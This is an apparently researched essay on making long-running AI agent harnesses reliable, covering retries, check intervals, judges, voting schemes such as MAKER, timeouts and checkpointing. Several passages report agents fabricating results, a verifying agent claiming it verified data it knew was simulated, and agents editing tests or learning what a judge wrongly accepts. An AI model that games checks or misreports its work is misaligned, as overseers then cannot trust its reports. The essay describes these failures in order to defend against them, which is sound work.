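In practice, retries help much less than they would if attempts were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites the coding agent USEagent, which solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. With independent attempts, it would have solved 87%. Another coding agent, OpenHands, went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with 79% if its attempts had been independent. Both agents are old by now, but METR's results showed that GPT-5, a later model, also solved some tasks every time and others never.

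Yang mainly argues that a failed attempt makes the next one worse if it stays in the context. A third coding agent, Verdent, solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts in the same context. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang calculates that a failed attempt multiplied the error rate per step by about seven. This is weak evidence, because Yang's model has one free parameter, set to match one observation. Fresh attempts fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts, so some tasks may have been too hard for the agent. The experiments on self-conditioning are a better reason to clear the context before a retry.

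A fresh attempt also needs something the failed one lacked. If segment 6 fails a test, the harness can restart from the code that segment 5 left and add the failing test's output to the instructions. After a second failure with the same output, it probably makes more sense to try a different model, change the instructions or ask a person than to try the same way a third time.

### How often to check

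Frequent checks save repeated work but cost more in total. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the balance. Suppose a job has *n* steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *ε*. A perfect check after every *k* steps costs as much as *c* steps, and the harness reruns a rejected segment until it passes. The expected cost of the job, measured in steps, is

(*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*) / (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

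This is the number of segments, times the cost of one attempt, times the average number of attempts. The cheapest segment length is

*k** = ½[√(*c*² + 4*c*/*h*) − *c*], where *h* = −ln(1 − *ε*)

which is close to √(*c*/*ε*) when mistakes are rare and checks are cheap.

With the error rate from the ten-segment example and a check that takes five steps, the best segment length is about 41 steps, or roughly four modules. The expected total is 500 steps with a check every 40, 616 with a check every 10, and 1,161 with a single check at the end. The best length falls to 19 steps if the check takes one step and rises to 78 if it takes 20. The time an agent spends reading its instructions and handover note at the start of a segment also belongs in *c*, because the agent repeats this reading on every attempt. A harness that checks or votes on every step is therefore worthwhile only if checks take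 very little work or mistakes are very common.

The interval between checks does not have to match the formula exactly. Checking every 100 steps would take about 547 steps in this example, only 9% more than checking every 40. The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, but Zhao and colleagues found that error rates in the calculation chains varied sharply from one point to another. A harness could reasonably check more often around the difficult parts, such as a date parser that many modules use.

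### Tests, schemas, models and people

A test runs the output and compares the result with what someone expected. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) recommends such checks wherever possible, because the agent can't pass them by sounding convincing. A type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data in a program, has the same advantage. But a test covers only the behaviour its author thought of. If no test for module 7 uses a timestamp near midnight, the confusion between UTC and local time may go unnoticed. An agent could also edit the tests, so the harness should run its own copy.

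A schema specifies the form of an output. For segment 6, it might require four file names, a commit number and a count of passed and failed tests. The harness can check this almost instantly and catch a missing file or a reply that broke off halfway. This check can't catch a false statement in the right form, such as a test count that the model made up.

A separate model can judge things that are hard to express as a test, such as whether the converted code still does what the original did. Its judgement is less reliable if it shares the agent's assumptions. In Dastidar's spreadsheet experiment, the check rescued six tasks when a small, specially trained model made the comparison, and two when the model that had edited the spreadsheet did. The experiment ran each version only once and didn't test an equally strong model from another company, so it can't separate the benefit of independence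 from that of special training.

Aksu suggests asking the judge to find a specific flaw instead of rating the work, and to show how it checked. The harness should also compare the judge's verdicts with known results whenever these become available, because agents can learn what a judge wrongly accepts. Aksu tested the framework only in simulation, with assumed error rates, so the tests don't measure how much these suggestions help with real models.

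A person can notice that the request was a mistake, or that a change is technically correct but unacceptable to users. Short outputs make this easier because a reviewer with only four modules to read can compare each one with its original and relate every change to one purpose.

Dividing the output doesn't reduce the total reading, though. Ten reviews of four modules each still cover forty modules, and by the eighth review the reviewer may be approving modules without much thought. Thoughtworks cites an industry review in which 61% of code changes submitted by agents had no recorded human review. It recommends running the mechanical checks first and saving people's attention for decisions that would be hard to undo. Each change should also come with a short summary in a fixed format that links every requirement to a test and its result and states the main risk.

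For the forty-module job, a person might read the first segment closely, because later ones will copy its patterns, then review the final submission and any changes to shared code. Tests could check most of the rest. A mistake in, say, module 26 could still get through, but a tired reviewer might have missed it too.

### Faults that span several segments

A job can fail even when every segment passes its check. Suppose segment 3 converts module 12 so that it saves times in seconds, and segment 8 converts module 31 so that it reads the same times as milliseconds. Each module's tests use their own sample data, so both pass. The fault is only in how the two modules work together, so a reviewer who sees one segment at a time has no reason to suspect it.

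Running the full test suite after every segment would catch some of these faults early, if at least one test passes data from module 12 to module 31. The harness can also add a rule to every segment's instructions, such as "store all times in milliseconds". Putting closely related modules in different segments makes these faults more likely.

A later check sometimes catches what an earlier one missed. *Bounded Loops* proposes planting a defect that the first check in a chain is known to miss and measuring how often the second finds it. Without this measurement, multiplying the miss rates of individual checks could greatly underestimate how often the whole chain misses a defect.

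### Where mistakes start in failed runs

How useful an intermediate check is also depends on when mistakes begin and whether they show any sign before the run ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a job. The runs came from two public collections, and most involved answering questions that required web research. For each run, the study identified the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure, then traced how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and what might have stopped it.

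In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the mistake typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the visible failure was another 67% of the run. At the same proportions, a mistake in the ten-segment job would enter in segment 2 and become visible in segment 9. But most of these runs were much shorter than 400 steps. One type had a median of 33 steps and the other nine, so the proportions may not hold for a long coding job.

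In 42% of the original mistakes, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact or result it had never obtained. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had seen.

Contrary evidence appeared before the failure in 68 runs, or 72%. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported that it had verified the gyms.

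These figures suggest that contrary evidence was often available for a check to find. They don't show that agents usually ignore such evidence, because all 95 runs failed, so the sample leaves out any in which an agent noticed the evidence, corrected the mistake and succeeded.

Some part of the system flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents retried, made a new plan or responded in some other way in 34. None of these responses completely removed the mistake. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one.

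Restoring the agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the mistake after the restore, because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. If coding agents fail in similar ways, rerunning a segment from the same handover note will often reproduce the error, so the harness will have to change the note or the plan first.

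The study also estimated which controls could have detected each mistake and reached the affected part of the system. More than one control could apply to the same run.

| Control | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Separate judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) |
| Fixed statement of the task and its scope | 64 (67%) |
| Checking beliefs against the actual environment | 41 (43%) |
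| Rule for ending a run that makes no progress | 38 (40%) |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 36 (38%) |
| Human review | 31 (33%) |
| Tests | 20 (21%) |

Tests probably rank low because research questions rarely come with any. In the forty-module job, they would catch many more mistakes. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with these controls, so the table shows where a control might have helped, not how many failures it would have prevented.

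Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. No human annotators repeated the work. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared the results with human labels for the step that decided each failure, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The two measure slightly different things, since a mistake can enter well before the decisive step, but the model placed the origin after the human label in 11 of the 88 runs. The systems are also older than the agents of late 2026, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about cases like PocketOS.

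One result comes from a text search of the larger collection and doesn't depend on the annotation. Of 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed the agent in charge for four of these 25 failures and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21.

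A check that looked only for an answer in the right format would have accepted all 25. Aksu recommends that a harness treat any crash, timeout or malformed output as a rejection, including a crash in the check itself. In the forty-module job, a segment whose test run dies halfway should therefore count as failed, even if every earlier test passed.

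## The extreme case: one model call for each step

If there is no test to check an output against, a harness can run the same piece of work several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system in which every segment is a single step. MAKER compared answers this way at every step of a job with more than a million steps and finished it without a mistake.

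The job was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests, reasoning models had to produce the whole solution themselves. They usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

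### How MAKER works

Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that involves another disk. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The next call includes that move and position, but nothing else from earlier calls.

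The harness makes the same call several times and counts identical replies, which must match in both the move and the new position. It accepts an answer once that answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If *k* is 3, the step is settled when the first three replies match, but if one of them differs, the leading answer needs at least four votes.

The harness discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format before it counts them, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. A long reply can be the result of a mistake. In one reply to step 539,011, the model treated disk 2 as free to move, although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves when there should have been only one according to the instructions, and kept repeating itself until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. A straightforward reply to another step took 256 tokens. The harness also doesn't try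 to repair bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have the move wrong too.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and that all wrong replies to a step agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. Those are the odds that the vote picks the right answer, and the chance that it does so on all *s* steps is

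(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With *p* = 0.99 and a million steps, a lead of one or two votes gives practically no chance of success. A lead of three gives about 36%, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so the job can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. A lead of five would be enough for a 99% chance over 99 million steps. For this reason, *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To reach a chance of success *t* on a long job, the required lead is approximately

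*k* ≈ ln(*s* / −ln *t*) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

rounded up. The average number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), or 4.1 in the example with a lead of four. The harness can collect the votes for a step in parallel, so a larger *k* adds cost but not necessarily much time.

This works only if *p* is above one half. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and keeps giving the same wrong answer, more voting makes the wrong result more likely. A vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and one that requires a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

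Meyerson and colleagues also calculate what happens if each call has to carry out *m* steps. A reply is completely right with probability *p*ᵐ, and two replies agree only if they match at every step. If one step costs *c*, the expected cost of the job is about

*csk* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1))

which grows exponentially with *m*. At *p* = 0.99 and with *k* held fixed, 100 steps per call cost 2.7 times as much as one step per call, and 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much.

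However, ten steps per call would cost only 9% more, so the formula gives little reason to prefer one step to ten. It also omits the cost of resending the instructions with every call, which favours somewhat longer calls. The better argument for single steps is that a short context may raise *p*, which the formula treats as fixed.

Running a test suite less often saves money, but a vote repeats the work itself, so voting on longer segments saves almost nothing.

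### The million-step run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues tried several on a random sample of steps and estimated what the whole puzzle would cost with each. Error rates stayed fairly stable as they added disks. gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning, was the cheapest proprietary model for a 95% chance of success. Its error rate on replies of normal length was around one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, they would solve the puzzle about 35% of the time with a lead of two and about 99.9% of the time with a lead of three, so they set *k* to 3.

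The experiment capped replies at 750 tokens. The first call for each step used a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose the most probable next token, and later calls used 0.1, which allows a little variation. The run took at least three calls per step, or more than three million in total. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially to zero, and every move was correct. In this run, accepting the first answer to get three votes would also have worked.

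Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong replies, the model read the third peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top and moved disk 13 onto it. It sometimes added disk 13 to the start of the list and sometimes to the end, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

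Both of those answers put a larger disk on a smaller one. The harness checked only that each of the twenty disks appeared once, so it counted both answers as valid votes. A few more lines of code could have rejected them without any voting.

### Errors that repeat across samples

The formula assumes that a mistake in one reply doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. In a trial before the main run, gpt-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 steps twice and didn't get any step wrong both times. This is limited evidence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, each pass would contain only about ten mistakes. The trial could easily have missed a tendency for one mistake in twenty to recur.

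The full run was about a hundred times larger, and some mistakes did recur. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. With long replies allowed, both were wrong on many more steps, especially when the harness tried to repair bad formatting. Discarding long and malformed replies reduced that number.

Red-flagging had little effect on the average error rate. About 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong, but such replies were rare. Red-flagging mattered mainly because it removed votes on the few steps where the model was likely to go wrong repeatedly.

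*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models such cases as a shared failure, which occurs with probability *q* and changes the error rate of all the voters at once. If the shared failure makes each voter wrong more than half the time, extra votes can't bring the error rate of a step much below *q*. For a million-step task to have a reasonable chance of finishing without an error, *q* would have to be around one in a million or less.

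*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* derives a similar limit for handovers. A million-step chain is likely to fail unless each handover has around a one-in-a-million chance or less of causing a failure, however good the voting is. MAKER can meet this condition because the harness passes on the complete position of the disks. A written summary of a software project would lose far more information.

Like retries, voting helps only with mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so a model's average accuracy isn't enough to predict how much voting will help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example in which models judged whether two questions mean the same thing. A mixture of three small models was 0.05 percentage points less accurate than one of them on a single call, but would be 4.6 points more accurate after five votes, according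 to the paper's calculations. Choosing a model by its cost and average error rate, as Meyerson and colleagues did, could therefore lead to the wrong choice for a less uniform task.

### What the design supplied in advance

The prompt gave MAKER's agents the strategy for solving the puzzle, and the researchers had defined each step as one move. Three short lists and the previous move contained everything the next call needed. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the harness could compare answers character by character. Because the researchers knew all the right answers, they could measure *p* before paying for the full run.

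The forty-module job has none of these advantages. The agent has to discover some of the work as it goes, as it did with the change to UTC, and the relevant state includes the whole program. Exact matching would also fail. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that correct programs can be written in many ways, so the votes for correct answers are split among different versions. Two good conversions of module 7 might differ only in a variable name, and the harness would count them as disagreeing.

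A short program could solve this puzzle without error by following the strategy in the prompt, so an obvious objection is that the task doesn't need a language model. The models can even write that program themselves, according to earlier work cited by Pushkin and Abbé, whose own experiments appear below. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle, but they used it to find out whether a system built from unreliable model calls could stay reliable over a huge number of steps. They also defend the goal of zero errors against the objection that real jobs can tolerate a few mistakes. Some safety-critical systems can't, they argue, and aiming for zero exposes rare errors that other tests would miss.

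This is a good defence of the puzzle as an experiment, and the run did succeed at a length where small departures from the theory could have ruined it. It is a less convincing case for using the method at work, because ordinary code can often carry out a step that has a known procedure, a complete state and one exact answer. The method would be more useful for steps that are easy for a model but hard to program, such as reading a badly laid out invoice, but those steps are also less likely to meet the conditions that made voting work.

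### Tests on other tasks

In an initial test without fixed instructions, Meyerson and colleagues used multiplication problems. Agents proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposals and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The agents had to work out the steps themselves, but each problem still had one exact answer.

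*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested single-step calls on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, *n* red and *n* blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again supplied a strategy that produces the shortest solution, and the voting rule required a lead of three votes.

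| Model | *n* (moves) | One call per step | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 (143) | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 (168) | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 (195) | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 (195) | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 (224) | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 (255) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 (288) | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 (323) | 0% | 0% | 80% |

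Voting could fail completely within 200 moves, although it had worked for a million in the Towers of Hanoi. The models were almost always right on most steps, but it failed because on a few hard ones they were wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong move. The length of the job can't explain the failures, since GPT-5.2 with voting did far better on 288 moves than on 255. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so mixing models might help.

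Most of these mistakes came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. In a long row of identical pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each piece its own number, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi.

Their voting test also left out red-flagging, and they consider it unclear how much red-flagging would help against consistent errors. It might have helped a lot with these errors. MAKER's harness rejected any position with a missing or extra disk, and an equivalent rule for Checkers Jumping would have rejected a board with the wrong number of pieces. The results show that voting alone can fail, but they probably understate how well the full method could do on this puzzle.

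Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to ask for more than one step per call when single-step replies disagree. The harness first collects several single-step replies and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The harness discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then takes a vote among the remaining sequences on the current step. Looking ahead helps because a model that gets a hard step wrong when it comes first may get it right as part of a longer sequence. With GPT-5.2, a correct first move made the rest of a sequence much more likely to be correct, just as earlier mistakes lead to later ones.

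With o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle, lookahead used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. Lookahead also didn't always solve more puzzles. With Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, ordinary voting solved every 224-move puzzle and lookahead solved 84%. On larger puzzles without voting, GPT-5.2 did better when it could choose how many moves to make in each call than when it was limited to one.

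*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to business documents. The system splits the processing of invoices, support tickets and contracts into small actions and runs each one five times with a mixture of small models. It groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If no group has at least 60% of the votes, it collects up to 13 answers. This happened for 8% of invoice actions, 12% of support ticket actions and 14% of contract actions.

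The company behind the system, Lyzr, reports that voting cut the error rate from 5% to 3.4 per million actions. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurements. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors at about 0.4 for one model, 0.18 after varying the temperature, and 0.08 for models from different families. Their formula for correlated errors gives an upper limit of

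(1 − *ρ*) × (error rate with independent votes) + *ρ* × (error rate of one call)

With a correlation *ρ* of 0.08 and 13 votes, the limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the formula doesn't support 3.4 per million unless *ρ* is below about 0.00005. The paper instead gives 0.99 as a tolerable correlation in a similar case, which appears to be a mistake. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting fails when a task is ambiguous or needs specialist knowledge that none of the models has.

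*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested splitting a task into small steps without voting. The task was to calculate the tax on 40 invented cross-border sales, which involved five decisions, such as the country of taxation and the rate. One worker making all five decisions was right 72% of the time, and five workers making one each were right 77% of the time. Two intermediate arrangements both reached 83%, but their lead over five workers was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance. When Santos inserted one false record in the correct format, every arrangement did worse, and performance dropped most in the most finely divided ones.

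In the forty-module job, voting would make most sense for narrow questions with a fixed set of answers. For each use of a date function, the harness could ask several models whether the surrounding code is written for UTC or local time, and send disagreements to a person. Running the tests is a better way to check a converted module than asking for five more conversions.

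## Timeouts, stalls and crashes

Checks, retries and votes deal with wrong output, but a run can also stop when the agent has made no mistake. Suppose the agent in the forty-module job converts module 25 correctly and starts the tests, but the test program never finishes. The run has stalled, meaning it makes no progress but has not ended. A timeout limits how long the harness waits, which turns the stall into a failure the harness can act on. A crash ends the run at once and destroys anything the harness had kept only in memory.

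### Ways for a run to stop

Many interruptions begin at the model provider. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists separate codes for a request that took too long (504), an overloaded service (529), a customer who has exceeded a rate limit (429) and an invalid or expired key (401). Anthropic's client software retries connection errors, rate limits and server errors twice by default, with a growing delay. Retrying helps with a short overload but not with an expired key. Code 429 can also mean that the customer has reached a monthly spending cap, in which case every retry fails until access resumes. A harness can detect this case because the response lacks the usual header that gives the wait time.

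A reply can also break off after it has started. Agents usually receive a model's reply as a stream, piece by piece. The server reports success when the stream opens, but an error can still follow, or the stream can go silent. If the harness requests the whole reply at once, the connection may carry no data until the model has finished, and some networks drop idle connections.

An agent can also lose the machine it runs on. Cloud hosts often shut down environments that look idle, and an agent can look idle while it waits for a slow tool or a person's approval. Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that made remote sessions stop silently when the server removed an idle environment. Logins can expire during a job too. In the forum thread *Experiencing inconsistent timeouts for Rovo MCP*, users of Atlassian's project-management tools complain that Claude Code keeps losing its login and that someone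 has to sign in again before the agent can continue.

An agent can cause its own stall by starting an installer that asks for a yes or no, or by requesting permission for an action, when nobody is there to answer. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026), a study of coding workflows, treats an unanswered approval request as a separate failure from running out of time. Anthropic describes a Claude Code setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission, so the agent can try something else.

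An agent that repeats the same failed call also makes no progress, although the run looks active. Harnesses can do this too. Claude Code used to retry a failed compaction indefinitely, until Anthropic limited it to three attempts.

### Detecting a stall

A hung tool and a slow one look the same from outside, since neither has returned anything yet. The harness therefore needs a rule for how long to wait. A request limit covers the time until a reply starts or finishes. An idle limit starts again whenever data arrives, so it catches a silent stream but tolerates a long reply. A total limit catches a stream that keeps sending data and never ends. Anthropic documents these defaults for Claude Code:

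| What the harness is waiting for | Default limit |
|---|---|
| A model's reply to start | 10 minutes per attempt |
| More data in a reply that has started | 5 minutes of silence, on most third-party connections |
| A shell command | 2 minutes, or up to 10 if the model asks for longer |
| A web page to download | 5 minutes |
| A stalled sub-agent | 10 minutes |
| A user's own script that keeps preventing the agent from finishing its turn | 8 times in a row |

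Claude Code also has timers that close a stalled stream. The timers share an idle limit, and if a user sets it below five minutes, Claude Code raises it to five, because a model can send no output for a while when it reasons.

Many harnesses also use heartbeats, short messages that a worker sends at regular intervals. If several in a row are missed, the harness treats the worker as crashed and starts its job elsewhere. But a heartbeat shows only that a process is alive, because one part of a program can keep sending heartbeats while another part waits forever.

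A progress report, such as "14 of 40 test files finished", is better evidence. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. According to its *Cancellation* page (2026), every request should have a timeout, which the client may restart when the tool reports progress. The client should still enforce a maximum, in case a faulty tool reports progress forever.

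Time limits often miss an agent that is busy with something useless. If it runs the same failing search every 20 seconds, each call finishes on time. A cap on steps or tokens limits the waste, and loop detection can end it sooner. The harness compares each tool call and its result with the last few, and intervenes if, say, three in a row are identical. It has to allow legitimate repetition, such as checking every minute whether a build has finished. It will also miss a loop if the agent changes a word each time, as the shopping agent did when it kept rewording its search. In the forty-module job, a limit on steps since the last module passed its tests would catch both kinds of loop.

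Detectors can also fail. Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that let a message for one tool call silently switch off the timer for another. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The longest-lasting were in the connections between components, where no test ran.

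### Choosing a limit

A short timeout frees the harness from a hung tool, but it also stops slow tools that are working properly. In the forum thread *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*, a Cursor user reports that tool calls failed after about 60 seconds even while the tool was reporting progress. A reply confirms that Cursor's client did not turn on the option to restart the timeout when progress is reported. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Type Alias RequestOptions* page, this option is off by default in the protocol's TypeScript library. The library also sets no maximum total time unless the developer does, although the protocol recommends one.

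Suppose the forty-module job makes 400 tool calls, of which four hang forever and another 20 are healthy but take between two and ten minutes. A two-minute limit wastes 8 minutes on the hung calls and 40 minutes on the healthy ones it kills, whose work still isn't done. A ten-minute limit wastes 40 minutes on the hung calls but kills no healthy ones. If the tools report progress at least once a minute, a two-minute idle limit wastes only 8 minutes and lets the slow calls finish.

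Time limits on whole runs can have a large effect on results. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, each with a time limit. More than half of the failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different sets of models, so this doesn't show which harness is slower.

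The researchers then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the normal time limit, and few timeouts remained except with small models. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a basic reference harness. The extra time closed most of that gap, and it shrank the gap for GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Some tasks remained unsolved even with the extra time.

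More time made little difference in *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data. Fewer than 0.6% of tasks reached the overall limit on steps or time, and raising that limit only prolonged unproductive loops. Raising the limit for a single step sometimes led agents to reason less effectively.

These results are compatible. A limit that almost no run reaches will mostly stop runs that are stuck, but a limit involved in half of all failures is probably cutting off useful work too. Operators can tell which is happening by reading what their agents were doing when time ran out. A reasonable starting point is to allow at least 1.5 times the time that a known correct solution and its tests need, which is the rule Buchanan and colleagues used to repair tasks with limits that were too tight.

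### How often services fail

Benchmark timeouts mostly measure how fast agents work, not how often the services they use break down. There is less evidence on breakdowns. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) searched the public issue records of 1,774 MCP tool servers and found 14,829 threads describing failures. About 70% concerned explicit error messages, 8% tools that never replied and 2% late replies. These are shares of reports, not of tool calls, and people are more likely to report a fault that persists.

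Of the 1,217 reports of tools that never replied, 963 described a fault that recurred on every call until someone fixed it, so a retry after a timeout would have hung again. The proportion is probably lower in practice, since few people report a fault that goes away by itself, but these reports are still a good reason to limit the number of retries.

Iannillo and colleagues also inserted faults between agents and their tools, in roughly these proportions. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and harness. A harness that detected only crashes would therefore have missed most of the damage. Only about a tenth of the fault settings involved delay or silence, and the rest produced error messages or wrong data. The larger of the two models tested, gpt-oss-120b, kept no greater share of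 its normal score than gpt-oss-20b.

Rate limits become a bigger problem when many agents share an account. *HiveMind* (2026) ran simulated agents against a simulated provider. With ten or more uncoordinated agents, the failure rate was between 72% and 100%. A scheduler that queued the requests lowered it to between 0% and 18%, though the work took longer. Dividing a job can therefore cause interruptions if the segments run at the same time. Ten agents that each convert four modules will reach a shared limit much sooner than one agent that converts all forty.

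Rates can also vary greatly between systems. For example, the content filter ended 26 of Magentic-One's 58 runs. None of these studies reports interruptions per hour of running, which is needed to calculate how often to save, so operators would have to get that figure from their own logs.

### Background requests

A harness can avoid some timeouts by not keeping a connection open while it waits. In OpenAI's background mode, the harness starts a request, receives an identifier and then checks at intervals whether the reply is ready. If the connection drops, the model keeps working. If the harness requested a stream at the start, it can resume the stream from the last numbered event it received. For requests with storage turned off, OpenAI deletes the reply after about ten minutes, so a harness that is down for longer can lose it.

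The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension that does the same for tools. According to its *Tasks* page, a server can return a task identifier instead of a result. A client that has saved the identifier can crash, restart and still collect the result. The forty-module job could run its full test suite this way without keeping a tool call open for half an hour.

Anthropic's *Batches* page describes another asynchronous service, which accepts many model requests at once and can take up to 24 hours to complete them. It would suit forty independent reviews of finished modules, but not a session in which each step must wait for the previous one.

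Background requests still need a time limit. OpenAI's status page records an incident with delays and timeouts in background mode. Developers also describe requests that never started in the forum thread *Background mode requests stuck in 'queued' forever*. The basic polling examples in OpenAI's guide keep polling for as long as the status is "queued" or "in progress", so they would wait forever if a request never left the queue.

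### What a timeout leaves unknown

Suppose segment 10 submits the finished change for review and receives no reply within 60 seconds. The request may have been lost, the server may still be processing it, or the server may have created the submission and only the reply was lost. All three cases produce the same timeout, so the harness can't determine whether the submission was created.

Cancelling a request doesn't guarantee that the server stops the action. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client should cancel a request when it stops waiting, but the cancellation can arrive after the server has finished. The server may also ignore a cancellation if it can't stop the action, and the client should ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels. With a background task, the server has to acknowledge the cancellation but doesn't have to stop the task.

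A dropped connection causes the same uncertainty. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), a broken response stream in the July 2026 version loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again under a new identifier. The new identifier doesn't indicate that the server may already have carried out the same request.

Repeating a request to list files is harmless, but repeating a payment request could charge a customer twice unless the service can recognise the repeat.

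### The cost of starting again

If the harness has saved nothing, an interruption sends the job back to the beginning. Suppose interruptions come at random at a constant rate of *L* per hour, and the job needs *T* hours without one. The chance of getting through *T* hours uninterrupted is e^(−*LT*), so the job takes e^(*LT*) attempts on average. All but the last end in an interruption, which makes e^(*LT*) − 1 interruptions. If *E* is the average total running time, the average number of interruptions is also *LE*. Setting the two equal gives

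*E* = (e^(*LT*) − 1) / *L*

With one interruption every 10 hours, a 30-hour job takes about 20 attempts and 191 hours, or almost eight days. If the harness saves the work every hour, the job becomes thirty one-hour pieces, each with its own restarts, and takes

30 × (e^0.1 − 1) / 0.1 = 31.6 hours

or about 32, before counting the time spent saving.

Shorter jobs gain much less from saving their progress. At one minute per step, the 400 steps of the forty-module job take 6.7 hours. With the same rate of interruptions, the job would take about 9.5 hours on average if it always restarted from the beginning, and 6.9 hours if it saved after each of ten segments.

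This is a reason to use checkpoints, which are saved states from which work can resume, but not necessarily to start fresh contexts. A long session can get the same benefit if the harness regularly saves the session's history along with the files.

Saving also takes time, so it is possible to save too often. Let *S* be the time one save takes, *M* the average time between interruptions, and *τ* the working time between saves. Saving adds *S*/*τ* to each hour of work. An interruption comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys *τ*/2 of work, which adds about *τ*/(2*M*) per hour. The total is smallest when these two costs are equal, at

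*τ* = √(2*SM*)

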